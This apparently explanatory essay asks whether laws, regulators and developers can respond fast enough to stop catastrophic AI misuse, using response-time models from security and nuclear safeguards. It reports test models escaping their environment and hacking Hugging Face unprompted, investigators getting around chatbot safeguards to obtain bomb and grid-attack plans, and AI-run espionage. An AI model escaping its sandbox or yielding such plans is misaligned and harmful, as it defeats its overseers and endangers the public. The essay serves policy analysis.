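# Can governance respond quickly enough to stop catastrophic misuse of AI?

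## What catastrophic misuse is and who is supposed to stop it

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. The most relevant systems are general-purpose models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text, images and code and can then write software, answer scientific questions or carry out tasks on a computer. Most people want these models for ordinary work, but a few may want help with an attack. Laws, regulators and the AI companies' own oversight are supposed to stop them. Whether they can do so in time depends on how fast the attack moves and how quickly someone can notice the misuse, tell a person with the power to act, choose a measure and carry it out.

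### Where the line falls

The casualty threshold for a catastrophe is a matter of convention, and others have since copied the figures California's lawmakers picked. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss. The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), a cut-off lawmakers chose to single out the leading companies.

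The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's figures, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

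The statutory definition overlaps only partly with misuse. SB 53 requires the damage to come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Help with a weapon is misuse in the ordinary sense, but a model can evade control without anyone misusing it. Under the cyberattack clause, someone who launches a model against a power grid and walks away may well be covered, but someone who directs the model step by step is providing human oversight and so seems to fall outside the definition, even if the blackout is the same. The list of conduct is therefore a poor guide to what misuse is, though the statute's figures are still a usable measure of scale.

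Misuse differs from accidents and loss of control because someone intends the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts "malicious use" and "malfunctions" in separate categories. Accidents are malfunctions, such as when a model gives a doctor the wrong answer or an automated agent deletes the wrong files. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported a milder incident in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without any person directing them.

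Everyday abuse of AI is deliberate, like catastrophic misuse, but smaller in scale. People already use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. AI-assisted fraud might cost more than a billion dollars in total, but that would be spread across many separate crimes, whereas the Californian threshold concerns a single incident. The difference also affects how quickly governance must respond. Police and companies can learn from early frauds how to stop later ones, but they may have no earlier cases to learn from before an attack that kills many people.

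Most discussion of catastrophic misuse concerns two kinds of attack. The first is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as electricity, water or hospitals, in which a model finds weaknesses in software and writes the code to exploit them. The second is an attack with a biological or chemical weapon, in which a model gives instructions and corrects laboratory mistakes for people who lack the training to make the weapon without help.

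### Hosted and open-weight models

Who can intervene depends heavily on where the model runs. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted during training and used to turn a user's request into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users reach the model over the internet through a website, an app or their own programs. Every request therefore passes through the developer's systems, where the developer can record it, refuse it or close the account that sent it. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can change the model or its filters for all users at once.

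An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Users run it on their own computers or rented ones, so the developer never sees their requests. Bengio and colleagues give good reasons to publish: researchers can study the model, firms and communities that could never afford to train one can use it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But malicious users can also remove the safeguards, for instance by training the model a little further on harmful examples. Sites that host the files can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but a determined one will have saved the file or can find it elsewhere. A developer that discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

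Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, estimate that open-weight models lag hosted ones by less than a year on prominent tests. A safeguard that exists only on the hosted version of a capability may therefore be useful only briefly. A stolen hosted model would pose much the same problem, since the thief would hold the weights and could run the model without the host's filters.

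### Who can act, and with what

The developer of a hosted model can usually act first, because it sees misuse earliest and needs nobody's permission to respond. It can block a single request, ban an account or withdraw the model from everyone. Companies run automatic classifiers that look for patterns such as requests for malicious software, and they close accounts that they can tie to known attackers. They can also pause their own work. After the July hack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). All of these measures depend on the company's willingness to use them, and very few work on a model whose weights are already public.

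Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can cut off a customer's access to their machines. This gives them some control over the use of open-weight models too, as long as the attacker rents hardware instead of owning it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method for tracing how a system's controls can fail, lists compute providers and network operators, along with regulators and incident-reporting hubs, among those who may be able to influence the outcome of a serious incident. Cloud providers' weakness is that they usually don't know what a customer is asking the model to do, only who pays and how hard the machines are working.

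Police and intelligence services can search premises, seize equipment and make arrests, whether the suspect used a hosted model, a downloaded one or none. Governments also hold classified intelligence about hostile groups, and AI companies cannot consult it. But governments usually lack the record of a suspect's requests to a model, which the developer holds if one exists.

California law gives regulators only modest powers. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but neither has the power to stop a release or shut down a model. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that state law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability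 to shut them down promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on "kill switches", among other things. New York has gone a little further in one respect, by giving a new office in its Department of Financial Services the authority to write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. At the federal level, Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that the administration's accord with AI companies lets them define the scope of their own oversight.

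Courts can order a company to stop doing something, impose a penalty or send an attacker to prison, but only after somebody brings a case. The only fast court order that SB 53 provides for protects employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. Legislatures cannot interrupt an attack, but they decide what everyone else on this list may do in future attacks.

### Reacting and preventing

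Reactive governance acts after a breach or a harm has begun, such as by banning an account, making an arrest or filing a lawsuit. Preventive governance sets conditions before a company trains, releases or offers a model. Most regimes mix the two. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, which is preventive. It also includes incident reports and penalties, which are reactive. The preventive requirements are light, however, because each company writes its own framework.

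New York's original RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Lawmakers removed that ban, and Cooley describes the amended act as a law of transparency and reporting. A regulator enforcing the ban could have objected to a model before anyone misused it, but the amended act lets a developer release the model as long as it makes the required disclosures.

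China treats prevention and reaction as parts of a single process. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes an emergency response law with four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, rescue, and reconstruction. Officials have used the scheme for natural disasters and epidemics, and a Chinese standards committee has since adopted a version for AI.

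Responding to one case is also different from changing the rules. Closing an account stops one user, while amending a statute stops nobody today but can bind every developer afterwards. For example, the July hack triggered none of California's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The Next Web reported that in August the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The amendment could not help Hugging Face, but it would have developers watch for the next such incident. A government might be good at acting faster than an attacker but hopeless at keeping its rules up to date with the technology, or the reverse.

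### What people disagree about

People who agree that catastrophic misuse is possible still disagree about when to act against it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that legislates early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof leaves society exposed. SB 53 is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can draw on. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report meant to guide California in implementing the act, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) observe that some risks that were hypothetical when it passed have now been documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. This evidence weakens the case for waiting but does not settle what a government should do.

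Some researchers would focus on helping governments react faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what happens if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. It recommends that governments keep emergency plans ready for a range of scenarios and carefully use AI to help officials work faster. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) supports this approach over forecasting, arguing that it is easier to work out what a government must be able to do than to guess which threat will arrive. Influenza topped the United Kingdom's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of Covid-19. The example is a good argument against over-specific plans, but a pandemic unfolds over months, and some attacks using AI might leave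 governments only hours to respond.

The opposite view is that only prevention works. Toner sets out the reasoning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* before rejecting it. Models keep getting better at coding and scientific research, at some point they could make it much easier to cripple infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and enough people would try. On this view, the dangerous capability must not spread in the first place. Open-weight release makes this argument much stronger, because nobody can recall the copies. However, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which models exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

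Others think that strong early powers would do more damage than the risk they address. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that misuse is a real risk and examines what it would take to suppress it the way governments suppressed the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. It was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide, whereas model weights are a file that can be easily copied and hidden. Toner shares the worry about authoritarian remedies and would rather use what she calls adaptation buffers, the intervals between a dangerous capability first appearing in a leading model and almost anyone being able to get it. Governments and companies would use that time to repair software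 and strengthen defences against disease. This approach still requires acting in advance, but it protects the targets instead of controlling the models, and it needs a buffer long enough to complete the repairs.

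## The timing condition

Emergency powers, faster officials and adaptation buffers all depend on a comparison between two lengths of time. Harm time runs from the first act that someone could detect to the point where nobody can prevent the harm any more. Response time starts at the same moment and has four parts. Reactive governance can prevent a catastrophe only if

detection time + reporting time + decision time + execution time < harm time.

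This inequality is the timing condition. Suppose a user asks a hosted model to help write software that would sabotage a water utility. Response time and harm time both start with the first suspicious request. Detection time lasts until someone at the developer recognises the requests as misuse, and reporting time lasts until that person tells someone with the power to act. Decision time covers choosing and authorising a measure, such as closing the account and warning the utility, and execution time lasts until the measure takes effect. Harm time ends when the software is running in the utility's controls and engineers can no longer remove it in time to prevent harm, which may be well before the water is contaminated or anyone falls ill.

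Because the parts add up, an hour saved on any of them is worth the same, and a long delay in any of them can use up all the available time. The slow part is often human decision-making. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) reports that even the slowest language model it tested could analyse five minutes of network activity in under two minutes, but observes that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of an incident's response time. Removing or rushing the humans is not an obvious solution. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that human approval is little more than a formality unless the approver has good enough information, enough time to weigh it, and the authority and practical means to change the outcome.

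### Time-based security

Security engineers have worked with versions of this inequality for decades. One for computer networks comes from Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*:

P > D + R

Here P is protection time (how long the defences delay an attacker), D is detection time, and R is reaction time. P corresponds to harm time, and R covers reporting, decision and execution.

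In a later article for *Cyber Defense Magazine*, Schwartau applies the formula to a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break within a second. It then takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who take another 20 to check the call and 20 more to send a car, which arrives in one to four minutes. Robbers who know this allow themselves two minutes. When P is zero the condition always fails, and the useful quantity is the exposure time, E = D + R, which here is at least 121 seconds. The owner then needs to know how much a thief can carry off in that time.

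The same sum gives a worse result for a computer network. Schwartau assumes an excellent detector that spots an intrusion in ten seconds, then allows two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a keyboard and two to fix the problem. The total is nine minutes and ten seconds, of which detection makes up less than 2%. A perfect detector would save only ten seconds, while notification alone can take as long as 64 hours in some organisations. Schwartau therefore wants managers to do most of the deciding before an intrusion, by agreeing which reaction follows which alarm, so that the person on duty can act first and telephone them afterwards.

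Early detection can be worth little if the defender cannot respond in time. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), which turns Schwartau's idea into a formal game between attacker and defender, gives the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked a flight to Rome in February 2014 and headed for Geneva. He reported the hijacking to ground control himself, which cut detection time sharply. But the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8 a.m., and the plane landed at 6:02.

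### Guards and intruders

Schwartau's inequality gives a yes or a no, but nobody knows in advance exactly how long an attacker or a guard will take. Engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had already dealt with this problem for the protection of nuclear sites. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a method simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and the result is the probability that guards reach an intruder before the intruder finishes. With a single sensor, the formulas are:

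P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

P(I) = P(A) × P(R|A)

P(D) is the probability that the sensor detects the intruder, and P(C) is the probability that the message reaches the guards. Their product, P(A), is the probability of an alarm. P(R|A) is the probability that the guards arrive in time, given an alarm, and P(I) is the probability of interruption.

To find P(R|A), the method compares T, the time the intruder still needs when the sensor goes off, with G, the guards' response time. It assumes that each follows a bell curve and that the two are independent:

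P(R|A) = Φ[(mean of T − mean of G) / √(variance of T + variance of G)]

The variance measures how widely a time spreads around its mean, and Φ is the standard function that converts a margin on a bell curve into a probability. If the guards and the intruder need the same time on average, the result is 50%. With several sensors, a later one matters only when every earlier one has failed to raise an alarm:

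P(I) = P(A₁) × P(R|A₁) + [1 − P(A₁)] × P(A₂) × P(R|A₂) + …

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, work through a saboteur's route to a target. The saboteur spends two minutes on the fence, two crossing open ground, three on a locked outer door, half a minute in a corridor and three on a second locked door, and is then six seconds from the target. The guards need four minutes on average to respond, and messages reach them 90% of the time. A camera halfway across the open ground has a 30% chance of spotting the saboteur when 7.6 minutes remain. The sensor on the outer door is 97% reliable but goes off with only 3.6 minutes left, so the guards usually arrive just too late. The sensor on the second door is equally reliable but adds practically nothing, because it goes off with only six seconds left.

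The probability of interruption is 35%. Improving the camera from 30% to 80% raises it to 75%. Halving the guards' response time instead raises it to 91%, because the outer door's alarm then comes early enough to be useful. Detection helps only if enough delay remains for the response. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook on the design of secure buildings, likewise has designers count delay only from the first point of detection, so a strong fence in front of the first sensor adds nothing to the total.

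Even if an AI company's filter recognises the last request before an attack with near certainty, it may do so too late for anyone to stop the attack. A much weaker signal from the attacker's first week could be more useful, although acting on weak signals means more false alarms.

EASI has its own weaknesses. It assumes that the time taken on one task doesn't affect the time taken on the next, and it depends on someone having sensible figures to enter. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, also of Sandia, criticise the traditional practice of adding up an intruder's task times with little regard for uncertainty or for the efficiency people lose over a long sequence of tasks.

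### Inspecting for nuclear weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, faces a slower race. Its inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, and they cannot be everywhere at once, so the agency has to decide how often to look. Its 2001 glossary ties the answer to conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The maximum time between a diversion and its detection should correspond roughly to the conversion time:

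detection time ≈ conversion time

The glossary then sets timeliness goals, which govern how often inspectors visit:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
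| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals apply when the agency is not satisfied that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, and it may allow longer in other cases. The conversion times assume an opponent who has already built the factories, tested the processes and assembled the rest of the bomb. They leave out transport and final assembly, which would give inspectors a little more time. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the same conversion times and describes detection time as an estimate of the time available for detection, so it does not measure how long inspectors actually take.

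The first row of the table is hard to defend. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepts the estimate of seven to ten days, noting that Los Alamos must have finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month goal therefore allows a prepared state to finish the parts before an inspector is due. Cochran's second, more serious objection is that even if inspectors noticed within the conversion time, agency staff would still have to write a report for the Board of Governors, and the board would have to report to the United Nations Security Council, before anyone could put diplomatic pressure on the state. The agency's rule allots all of harm time to detection, leaving none for reporting, decision or execution.

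The goals were never meant to be exact. According to Cochran, an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and limited money and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, describe disagreement over what timeliness was for, how to define it, how much of it the agency needed and whether sharper detection would be a better investment than faster detection. Slow inspections may still deter a government that expects to be found out eventually and fears the consequences, but they are little help against an attacker who expects to die or disappear.

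### A worked example with repeated attempts

All three fields analyze attacks one at a time. But catastrophic misuse may involve many attempts, and one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much difference this makes.

Suppose harm time and response time both follow exponential distributions, meaning that an event is equally likely to happen in the next hour however long everyone has already waited. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical study of layered defences, considers this reasonable for detection when there is no reason to think an attacker becomes easier or harder to spot over time. Let the mean harm time be h and the mean response time r. Harm then arrives at a rate of 1/h per day and the response at a rate of 1/r, and the chance that the response comes first is its share of the combined rate:

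(1/r) / (1/r + 1/h) = h / (h + r)

With h of 10 days and r of 3 days, the response comes first 10 times in 13, or 77% of the time. For a single attempt that might be tolerable. The chance of stopping all of N independent attempts is

[h / (h + r)]^N,

and for 20 attempts this is about 0.5%. On average, between four and five of them would get through.

For a 95% chance of stopping all 20 attempts, the mean response time would have to fall from three days to about 37 minutes. For a 95% chance of stopping a single attempt, it would have to be about 12.6 hours. At this level of confidence, doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the mean response time required.

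So far the example assumes that someone detects every attempt eventually. Let q be the chance that an attempt is detected at all, which plays the part of P(D) × P(C) in the Sandia model. The chance of stopping all N becomes

[q × h / (h + r)]^N.

If q is 90%, the monitors miss one attempt in ten, and even an instant response stops all 20 attempts only about 12% of the time. For an instant response to stop all 20 at least 95% of the time, the monitors could miss no more than about one attempt in 390.

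Nor can fast detection make up for slow action. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) analyses a race in which detection takes a random time, with mean d, and the measures that follow take a fixed time m. The chance of prevention is then

[h / (h + d)] × e^(−m/h),

where e is about 2.718. The paper's own illustration has a mean harm time of 50 seconds and a mean detection time of 10. Prevention succeeds 83% of the time if the measures take effect at once, and 46% if they take 30 seconds. With those 30 seconds fixed, even instant detection would raise the figure only to 55%.

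Using AI to speed up the defence may not help either if attackers speed up as well. The formula depends only on the ratio of h to r, so making both sides ten times faster leaves the 77% unchanged. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, finds the same in a model of computer intrusions, and adds that faster attackers can make more attempts in the same period. This lowers the odds of stopping all of them, even though the odds of stopping each one stay the same.

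### Assumptions that make the result too gloomy

The 37-minute figure depends heavily on the exponential distribution, under which an attack can succeed almost as soon as it starts. In the example, about one attempt in 390 does its harm within the first 37 minutes, and those few quick attempts determine the response time. Many real attacks take some minimum time to prepare, because an attacker has to obtain materials, grow something or find a way into a network.

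One way to allow for this is to split the attack into steps. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) considers an attacker who works through a series of steps until a defender returns at a random moment. The number of steps completed follows a geometric distribution, so each further step multiplies the attacker's chance of finishing by the same fraction. If the ten-day attack has five steps averaging two days each, and the mean response time is still three days, that fraction is 60%. The attacker then completes all five steps before the response about 8% of the time, compared with 23% in the single-step version.

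Some attempts also fail without anyone stopping them, because software crashes, lab cultures die or conspirators quarrel. The basic formula wrongly counts these as catastrophes. The table applies these corrections one at a time to the same invented example, along with the effect of missed attempts. The last column gives the mean response time needed for a 95% chance that all 20 attempts end harmlessly.

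| Version of the example | One attempt ends harmlessly | All 20 end harmlessly | Mean response needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 77% | 0.5% | 37 minutes |
| Five steps of two days each | 92% | 20% | 21 hours |
| At least five days' preparation, same mean of ten | 93% | 23% | 28 hours |
| Nine in ten attempts would fail unaided | 98% | 63% | 6 hours |
| One in ten attempts escapes detection | 69% | 0.06% | No speed is enough |

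If an attack needs at least a few days of preparation, the required response time rises from minutes to about a day. The 37-minute requirement is therefore probably far too strict for an attack that involves laboratory work. A cyberattack that an AI system can launch and repeat within hours may have no such minimum preparation time.

The formula also treats a late response as worthless. In an article for *Times Higher Education*, Schwartau measures the risk to a network by how much free time an intruder has to do damage, so every minute saved reduces the risk. If malicious software is spreading through a hundred hospitals, a response that arrives after the tenth still protects the other ninety. How much a late response helps depends on the attack. Closing an account after its owner has released a pathogen saves nobody, although a quick public health response still might.

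### Assumptions that make the result too hopeful

A capable attacker looks for the weakest point, but the example gives every attempt the same odds of being stopped. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, a training tool built on the EASI method, searches a site for the routes with the lowest probability of interruption, and a planner should judge the site by those. If one method of attack in the example took a day on average instead of ten, the chance of stopping it would fall from 77% to 25%, and attackers who knew this would all use it.

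Lohn notes that intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so the fastest method is not always the most dangerous. But the formula assumes that harm time and response time are unrelated. An attacker who finds a method that is both quick and quiet shortens harm time and lengthens response time, and the true odds are then worse than those calculated from the two averages.

Attackers can also learn from failure. Lohn compares independent attempts with an extreme case in which each layer of defence holds once and never again. If ten layers each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts gets through is about one in a thousand. An attacker who learns from every failure gets through all ten layers in 20 tries. In practice, each try is also a chance to catch the attacker, and Lohn assumes that defenders who catch one can see which layers broke and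 repair them. Twenty attempts by one patient group are therefore a different problem from single attempts by twenty groups, but the formula gives the same result for both.

The response may not work. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* notes that its formulas assume a measure succeeds once complete, and that they omit any harm the intervention causes. Someone whose account a company has closed may open another and continue the attempt with most of the preparation done. Several attempts at once would also compete for the same investigators, which would increase the mean response time.

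The last assumption, that attempts are independent, could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. Suppose the 90% detection rate reflects a one-in-ten chance that the monitors cannot detect a technique that all 20 attackers use. With an instant response, the chance of stopping every attempt is then 90% instead of 12%. An average of two attempts still get through, but in any given case either all 20 do or none do.

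## How long misuse takes, from first request to harm

Harm times vary too much for one figure to fit every case, so the ten days in the worked example were only an illustration. Some intruders spread through a company's network within a minute of breaking in, while Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, worked on biological weapons for years in the 1990s without killing anyone with them.

Harm time also depends on who can see what the attacker is doing. The developer of a hosted model can see an attacker's planning from the first suspicious request. If the attacker uses a downloaded model, harm time starts only when they probe a network, buy equipment or tell somebody. The attack takes just as long, but defenders have less time to respond.

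### Inside a network

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time between getting into one machine and moving to others on the same network. Criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than the year before, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the thieves began copying data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike links the overall speedup to AI but does not say that the fastest group used it.

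Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports an even shorter figure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group receiving the access, often to lock the victim's files and demand a ransom, was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. It fell mainly because the groups now divide the work better, with the first often installing the second's tools during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In one of them, the second group did nothing by hand for about 70 minutes, then destroyed the backups and locked the victim's machines. Those 70 minutes gave defenders a real chance to intervene, far longer than the 22-second median suggests.

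A breakout or a hand-off is not harm in itself, but either can happen long before anyone notices the intruder. Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days in a network before discovery, and 122 days in espionage cases. Victims who found the intruders themselves took about nine days, while those who learned of them from outsiders took 25. Some spies stayed for nearly 400 days in networks whose owners typically kept records for only 90, so nobody could reconstruct how they had got in. These figures measure time to detection, and a saboteur who needs a few hours could finish long before the ninth day.

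The target's own security staff are best placed to see an intrusion, and they found the first evidence in 52% of Mandiant's cases. But they don't always act on it. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes tests by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) at two critical-infrastructure organisations. One security team stopped the first simulated intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue.

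Most of these intrusions were crimes or espionage that fell far short of a catastrophe. Sabotaging a power grid usually takes longer, because the intruder has to get from office computers to the computers that control the equipment and then learn how to misuse them. The hackers who cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the utilities' networks for at least six months.

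NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, is one of the few cyberattacks clearly above California's $1 billion threshold. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya crippled companies around the world within hours, but the security firm ESET found that since April the attackers had been tampering with updates to the Ukrainian accounting program they used to deliver it. Harm time was therefore about ten weeks for anyone who could have spotted the tampering, and at most a few hours for anyone who noticed only the outbreak.

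### From a published flaw to an attack

Many intruders get in through a flaw in the target's software. Once the flaw is public, the software's users must install a patch before attackers exploit it. According to figures from the security company Rapid7, attackers exploited severe flaws an average of three days after publication in the third quarter of 2026, and 71% of exploitation came within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The sample was small, at 43 newly exploited flaws.

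Mandiant's average, which measures the time from a patch's release to an attack, is worse. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative average means that attackers often struck before a patch existed, when even users who installed every patch immediately would have been exposed. The two averages are compatible, because Mandiant's includes flaws that attackers were using before the software's makers had a fix.

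In November 2026, attackers began exploiting flaws in OpenEMR within 24 hours of the flaws receiving public identifiers, according to *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026). An estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use this medical-records program. The attackers hit decoys, which were deliberately vulnerable copies that the security company VulnCheck had set up in seven countries. One intruder stole the database passwords and set up a way back in within four minutes. The decoys had no patients to harm, so the case is evidence only of how quickly attackers try to break in. VulnCheck saw the attacks at once, but in early December CISA's public list of flaws under attack still included none of OpenEMR's.

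Defenders also have far more security flaws to deal with. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to find flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives another count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

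Attackers exploit very few of the software flaws that are disclosed. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says it has held steady, but a steady share of a doubled total means roughly twice as many exploited flaws, or around 1,400. This calculation is unreliable, since the number of recorded flaws has grown partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. Google, which counts only flaws both disclosed and exploited within the period, found 141 between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly rate is about two-thirds higher, so exploitation has grown, though apparently more slowly than discovery.

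The concentration helps defenders, who can repair the most likely targets first. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) recommends setting priorities by the likelihood of exploitation, how exposed a system is and how far the damage could spread. Defenders who rush to patch everything may cause some of the disruption themselves. Lichtenberg quotes a security executive who says that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. The US Director of National Intelligence linked a November outage on a classified network to patching.

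### How much of the speed comes from AI

The acceleration is much better documented than AI's role in it. CrowdStrike reports that attackers who use AI increased their operations by 89% in 2025. But Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, because the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and technical failures. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher said in July 2026 that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered, and that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

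By September, Google's researchers had concluded that AI was measurably changing how quickly vulnerabilities are exploited, as well as how quickly they are found. They suspect that attackers use it to turn published patches and announcements into working attacks faster, which would leave defenders less time to patch. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and that people still chose the targets. The 8% figure may be too low, because victims often cannot tell which tools an intruder used.

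AI can also take over several stages of an attack, as it did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, calls this an emerging trend. It also describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on poorly protected devices. When more people can carry out attacks, there are more attempts, which may matter more for catastrophic misuse than cutting a few minutes from the breakout time of already fast professionals.

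### The chatbot test

GAO also tested how quickly a chatbot could help someone plan a physical attack. In April 2026 its investigators posed as attackers and used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the developers' knowledge. They randomly assigned each chatbot a scenario, either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

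GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that chatbots produced four attack plans, each in under 12 hours. Two plans were for vehicle bombs designed to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the power grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. All the plans named a specific target. Investigators checked them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. GAO says the chatbots combined existing information into workable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months.

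Each chatbot's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. One developer later went through more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with GAO. About a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The developer therefore had around 200 refused or redirected prompts in its records. This is fairly encouraging for detection, since a real attacker who behaved like the investigators would have been visible well before completing the plan. However, the refusals did not prevent the investigators from getting what they wanted.

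The test has serious limits, many of which Lichtenberg describes. GAO ran it only once per chatbot, which is not a statistical sample, and did not try out every step. Some details were wrong, including a map with roads in the wrong places. OpenAI and Google said that the investigators had used older models. All four runs used a chatbot. GAO did not time the same investigators working without one, so "weeks or months" is not a measured comparison. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators knew how to get past safeguards.

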